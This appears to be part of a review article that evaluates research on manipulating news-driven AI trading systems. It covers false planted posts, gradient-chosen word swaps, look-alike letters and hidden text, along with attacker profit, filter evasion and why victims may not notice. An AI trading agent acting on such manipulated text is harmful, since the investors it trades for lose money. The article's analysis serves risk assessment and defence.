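All four backtests replay historical prices, which stay the same whatever the simulated investor does. This simplification is reasonable for one small account. It fails if many agents place the same order at once, or if one agent places a very large order, because buyers then drive up the price and pay more for later shares.

Wang and Saxena estimate this cost separately using Kyle's λ, which measures how much each unit of buying or selling moves the price. Their value for a thinly traded stock is about 10⁻⁷. If this means that each dollar of buying raises the price by one ten-millionth, an order for $16,000 raises it by 0.16%. The average share then costs 0.08% extra, which adds about $13 to the order and fits their range of $5 to $20. The cost would be lower for the large and mid-sized companies in the backtest.

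They estimate the total by multiplying this cost, roughly $10 per agent, by the number of agents. As they acknowledge, the total grows faster than that when the orders arrive together, because each agent also pays for the price rise that the others cause. With a constant λ, ten agents would pay about 100 times as much in total as one agent, or $1,280. For hundreds of agents, the calculation gives implausibly large price moves, and nobody has measured how many agents would react to the same post. The backtests are therefore of very little use for estimating the damage from a widely read fake post.

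### Who gets the money?

The victim's loss can be almost unrelated to the attacker's profit. When look-alike letters make a trading system miss a good purchase, the gain goes to the people who kept the shares, and the attacker receives nothing. Rizvani and colleagues assume an attacker who only wants to reduce the victim's returns, which might suit a competitor but not someone trying to steal money.

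To profit, an attacker has to buy the stock before the victims trade and sell it after their trades have moved the price. Suppose the attacker buys $50,000 of a thinly traded stock and then posts false good news, and ten agents respond by buying $16,000 each. With the λ above, the agents raise the price by 1.6%, and the attacker makes about $800 before fees. If the price later returns to where it started, the agents lose about $2,080 in total. The attacker gets less than half of this, and the rest goes to the others who sold to the agents. If real good news instead lifts the stock by a further 5%, the agents make money and the attacker still keeps the $800.

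The attacker's profit depends on how far the victims' trades move the price and how much stock the attacker could afford to buy beforehand. None of the four backtests measures either quantity. Even the repeated good news that left victims $1,309 better off could have been profitable for an attacker who bought first, so someone may have manipulated an agent even if its account balance is healthy. An attacker would have earned little or nothing from most of the losses in these studies, because one small portfolio's trades hardly move the share price of a company like Tesla or Nvidia.

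## Could these attacks work on real trading systems?

In the experiments, the researchers gave the altered text directly to the model. A real attacker has to get it past any filters and vendors that come before the model, usually without knowing which model it is. Posting false news on social media requires the least knowledge of the system, and small trading agents that collect news from open sources are probably the most exposed to it. An attack that relies on one carefully chosen word in a tweet requires so much inside knowledge that it would probably fail against a professional firm.

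### How much does the attacker have to know?

Xie and colleagues used the victim model's gradients to find the most damaging word, and an outsider doesn't have those gradients. Their solvers also had all of the day's tweets about the company. An attacker who posts at noon doesn't know what others will post that afternoon, so the word they chose may no longer be the most damaging when the model makes its forecast. Posting at the last minute would help, but only if the attacker knows when the firm runs its model.

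An outsider could instead choose the word with a substitute model, such as the trained copy of Stocknet that the researchers published, though they didn't test this. If words chosen this way worked no better on the target model than random ones, the attack would reverse only about a quarter as many of Stocknet's correct forecasts as it did when the word was chosen using Stocknet itself. Not knowing the model would weaken an attack on FinLSTM much less, because random swaps already worked fairly well on it.

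Qin and colleagues measured a high transfer rate between public text classifiers and models fine-tuned from them. That rate is a reasonable estimate for a firm that adapts FinBERT, but it is probably far too high for a firm that trains its own network from scratch, because that network shares no parameters with Stocknet.

The invisible edits need no gradients. Rizvani and colleagues used the same look-alike letters and hidden phrase against all ten models, so their experiment also tests whether the attacks transfer between models. Look-alike letters affected the trading system on 8.3% of the attacked days when it used o3, but on 80.4% when it used FinGPT.

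These two percentages need some caution because the researchers may have reused the headline results instead of counting affected days in the simulation. For all nine models that replaced FinBERT, the share of affected days equals, to the decimal, the drop in the share of headlines matched to the right company. A count of days should have given different numbers, since a company often has several headlines in a day and not every lost headline changes a trade.

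Firms also have little reason to choose the most robust model. Without an attack, the system gained 19.5% with FinLLaMA and 16.8% with o3. The difference could easily be luck, but a firm that compared only past returns would have picked FinLLaMA, one of the most fragile models.

Planted claims transfer well between models. Wang and Saxena wrote theirs without querying the agent, and the ones that worked best on GPT-4o-mini also changed many of the orders that three other models placed. This is probably because a false report works through its meaning, and even models with quite different weaknesses will treat a chief executive's arrest as bad news.

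### Would the text reach the model?

Xie and colleagues argue that their altered tweets would pass a relevance filter because they copy tweets about the right company. They also expect the tweets to get past human checks and Twitter's content moderation, because the meaning hardly changes. They tested none of these filters. The similarity could also make the tweets easier to detect, because many systems, including Karaoglu and Gowda's, remove duplicates. A filter that also catches near-copies would easily find a tweet that differs from another by one word.

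The tweets are also old, dating from 2014 to 2016. Several of the published examples are spam, so a firm with a decent spam filter would have removed both the original and the altered copy. Twitter, now called X, has since started charging for bulk access to posts, which probably reduces the number of small trading systems that receive them, though attackers can still post.

Wang and Saxena assume that the agent's news includes social media, investor forums and press-release sites, and that nobody checks it for accuracy. They acknowledge that a system might take only the top few headlines about each company, in which case a post from an unknown account would have to rank above professional news. In their test with ordinary headlines, they placed the false claims at the top themselves, so the results apply only to claims that have already ranked that high.

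A licensed news feed is harder to attack because outsiders can't post to it. Rizvani and colleagues describe three other ways to tamper with its headlines. A writer or editor could alter a headline before publication, or someone could intercept it on the way to the trading system. Someone could also change it at the news vendor, though they consider this very unlikely. All three require either a job in the news business or a break-in. The hack of the Associated Press shows that break-ins happen, but a hacker who controls a news agency's account can publish a false story and has little need to add invisible letters to a real one.

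It is also unclear whether an invisible edit would remain in a headline after passing through a news vendor's systems. The researchers bought their headlines from the vendor Refinitiv and altered them just before the model received them, so their experiment didn't test this. They don't know whether vendors clean their text. Look-alike letters are ordinary characters and would probably remain. Hidden text depends on web code, and a feed that delivers plain text might remove the hidden words or display them to everyone. Customers can't rely on the contract for protection, because Refinitiv's terms don't guarantee that the service is free of errors or omissions.

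### What common software lets through

Some firms collect news from the web themselves. Rizvani and colleagues checked four code libraries for extracting text from web pages and three platforms for developing and testing trading strategies. The table shows their default behaviour in mid-2025.

| Software | Type | Hidden text | Look-alike letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrapy | Library | Kept | Kept |
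| BeautifulSoup | Library | Kept | Kept |
| Cheerio | Library | Kept | Kept |
| newspaper3k | Library | Partly removed | Kept |
| QuantConnect | Platform | Not filtered | Not detected |
| OpenBB | Platform | Not filtered | Not detected |
| Backtrader | Platform | Not filtered | Not detected |

The result for the libraries is convincing but not surprising, since they are designed to return what the page contains. The researchers blame developers who pass the output to a model without cleaning it. They also note that none of the libraries normalizes Unicode, but normalization wouldn't have repaired the Cyrillic letters.

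Calling all three platforms "vulnerable" is a little harsh. Backtrader, for example, passes headlines unchanged to the user's own code, which can clean them. None of the three is a fund or a broker, and a professional firm may well add its own filters. The checks still show that a developer who connects these tools to a language model and does nothing else will have an exposed system. Rizvani and colleagues warned the platforms' maintainers in September 2025, so newer versions may behave differently.

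### What 27 practitioners said

In the same month, the researchers invited 83 people who work in financial technology to fill in a questionnaire, and 27 did. Twelve worked in asset management and eight at hedge funds. About half were quantitative researchers.

Sixteen respondents (59%) said that data providers prepare the news used for analysis or trading, and ten named an in-house team. Respondents could choose more than one answer. If this is typical, most altered headlines would have to pass through a data provider, a step the experiment skipped.

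Nineteen said that using AI for sentiment analysis or news-driven trading was at least somewhat common in their industry, but only nine used AI to score news sentiment themselves or planned to, compared with 13 for summarising research. A mistake in a summary can still mislead an investor, but a person has a chance to notice it before trading.

Fifteen respondents said it was somewhat realistic that manipulated or malicious news could mislead an AI system into a wrong trade, and nine said it was very realistic, together making up 89% of respondents. The question covers ordinary false stories, so someone who remembered the Associated Press hoax could reasonably have answered "very realistic" without believing that look-alike letters are a threat.

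The sample is too small and selective to estimate how common any of this is, and the researchers decline to generalise from it. They approached people they found through LinkedIn and other public sources, and two-thirds didn't answer. Those who did may have been unusually interested in AI or its risks. Even if the 27 were a random sample, the 59% would be compatible with a true figure from about 41% to 75%.

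### Is text enough to change the trade?

News strongly influenced Rizvani and colleagues' system because its two signals, the price forecast and news sentiment, are on very different scales. With equal weights, a forecast rise of 1% adds 0.005 to the total, while an average sentiment of 0.12 adds 0.06, or 12 times as much. Unless tuning gave sentiment a very small weight, the news usually outweighed the price forecast. This may be why every look-alike attack on the original version changed at least one trade.

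A fund can limit the influence of text by averaging many signals on the same scale. If it uses 20 signals that each range from −1 to 1, flipping the news signal from 1 to −1 lowers the average by only 0.1. The fund might buy fewer shares, but it would rarely switch from buying to selling.

A trading agent doesn't give its inputs fixed weights, so one striking report can decide a trade, as it did in Wang and Saxena's tests. They consider their agent's simple design realistic for private investors, because more elaborate agents can take minutes to decide, and by then the news has lost much of its value. This is a good argument if the investor wants to trade on breaking news, but it's not clear that many private investors use agents for this.

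### AI agents at retail brokers

Several brokers began letting AI trade for their customers in 2026. On 31 March, the American online broker Public started offering agents that carry out customers' instructions on its platform (Public, 2026). Robinhood followed on 27 May. Its customers could connect their own agents to a separate account and have them trade shares (CNA, *Robinhood opens platform to AI agents for trading, credit card purchases*). In September, Robinhood introduced its own agents for millions of users, with a choice of OpenAI or Anthropic models (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*).

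Interactive Brokers initially let AI tools prepare orders, which the customer had to approve. Its new Autonomous Trading service lets eligible customers remove that requirement, so a connected AI can submit orders by itself from a separately funded part of the account. Bulusu (2026) reported the change on 22 October in *Interactive Brokers rolls outs natural language AI trading interface*.

These launches don't show how many agents trade on news. In Public's examples, agents react to a fall in an index fund or a high bank balance. Most of Interactive Brokers' examples also rely on numbers, such as trimming any holding above 10% of the portfolio. The Paypers' *Robinhood launches agentic trading and credit card* lists three initial uses for Robinhood's service: rebalancing a portfolio, investing in a theme, and betting that prices will return to their average. A false headline can't trigger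 a rule that depends only on prices unless it moves the market first.

Customers can go well beyond these examples, though, particularly when they connect an outside agent that also searches the web. The broker Moomoo advertised that its version gives the customer's AI "ears" for the news and "hands" to trade, according to The Business Times' Chinese-language article *人工智能现可访问您的券商账户。您应该授权吗？*. Wang and Saxena report that Robinhood had more than 150,000 accounts for agents by September 2026. If even a few percent of them traded on news, thousands would be potential victims. But one can't tell from the number of accounts how many are active, how much money they hold or what text their agents receive.

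Requiring the customer to approve each order helps against some attacks more than others. A customer may notice when an agent proposes selling everything because of a story that no major newspaper has covered. Hidden text is harder to catch, because the customer sees a normal headline and may assume that the agent has more information. If look-alike letters make the system miss good news, there may be no order to approve.

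Institutional investors have long used automated systems and have recently begun investing in agents too, according to Semafor's *Robinhood allows users to use AI agents to trade stocks*. Large institutions can afford licensed news and staff to monitor their models, so results from retail trading systems probably overstate the risk to institutions.

The official concerns that Wang and Saxena cite are mostly about many agents doing the same thing at once. In mid-2026 the Bank of England warned that autonomous agents could cause a market meltdown. In June, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the Securities and Exchange Commission 13 questions, including some about herding and correlated trades. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) also describes lawmakers' questions about investor protection after Robinhood's launch. False news could set off such herding, but agents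 could also herd without an attacker.

Gary Ang, who used to head AI risk at Singapore's central bank, told The Business Times that instructions hidden in websites or emails could trick an AI agent into taking unauthorised actions. This is called prompt injection, and an attacker can reach an agent more directly through a customer's email than through a public news feed.

Published designs offer little protection against false news. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic trading schemes and found none that both checks where a news item came from and compares it with other sources. Seven of the 15 had released their code, and none of the seven enforces a limit on losses or positions outside the language model. The code also can't send orders to a broker, so anyone trading with it would have to build that part and could add limits there. The review is good evidence that researchers have neglected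 these protections, but it doesn't show that brokers have neglected them too.

### Would anyone notice?

The real incidents these researchers cite, including the Associated Press tweet and the fake press release about Emulex, are ordinary false stories that also fooled people, not examples of optimised or invisible wording. Rizvani and colleagues searched more than 25,000 research papers for earlier experiments, not for attacks on real firms.

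Real attackers may prefer an ordinary lie, which requires no knowledge of the model, works on people as well as software, and can move the price enough for the attacker to profit. An invisible edit draws less attention, because the headline looks normal and gives nobody a reason to complain. By contrast, the public soon learns that a report of explosions at the White House is false, and regulators treat planting such stories as market manipulation.

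The victim may not notice the attack. After most of the simulated attacks, Rizvani and colleagues' system still made a profit, though a smaller one. A firm that doesn't suspect an attack has no reason to rerun its trades with the original headlines, which would reveal the loss. If a portfolio's annual return typically varies by 15 percentage points from its average, its return over 14 months varies by about 16 points. The average loss of 3.67 points from a look-alike attack is less than a quarter of that, so it would look like normal variation.

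Monitoring the model's confidence might not help. With hidden text in the headlines, o3's average confidence in its sentiment scores rose by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, so an alarm for unusually low confidence would miss many of these errors.

Even a firm that found the responsible text might struggle to prove that it was a deliberate attack. A badly chosen word in a tweet looks like a typing mistake, and a flattering sentence in a press release looks like public relations. Companies adapt their filings to the software that reads them, but they may also want to impress human readers. Rizvani and colleagues add that a publisher accused of altering a headline could call it an honest mistake. The firm may also prefer to keep the details quiet, because publishing them would reveal how its trading system works.

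Attacks that use look-alike letters or hidden text leave better evidence, provided that someone has kept the original files. News vendors could easily search their archives for company names that mix Latin and Cyrillic letters. If a search of several large archives found none, that would be much stronger evidence against past attacks of this kind than the lack of complaints from victims.
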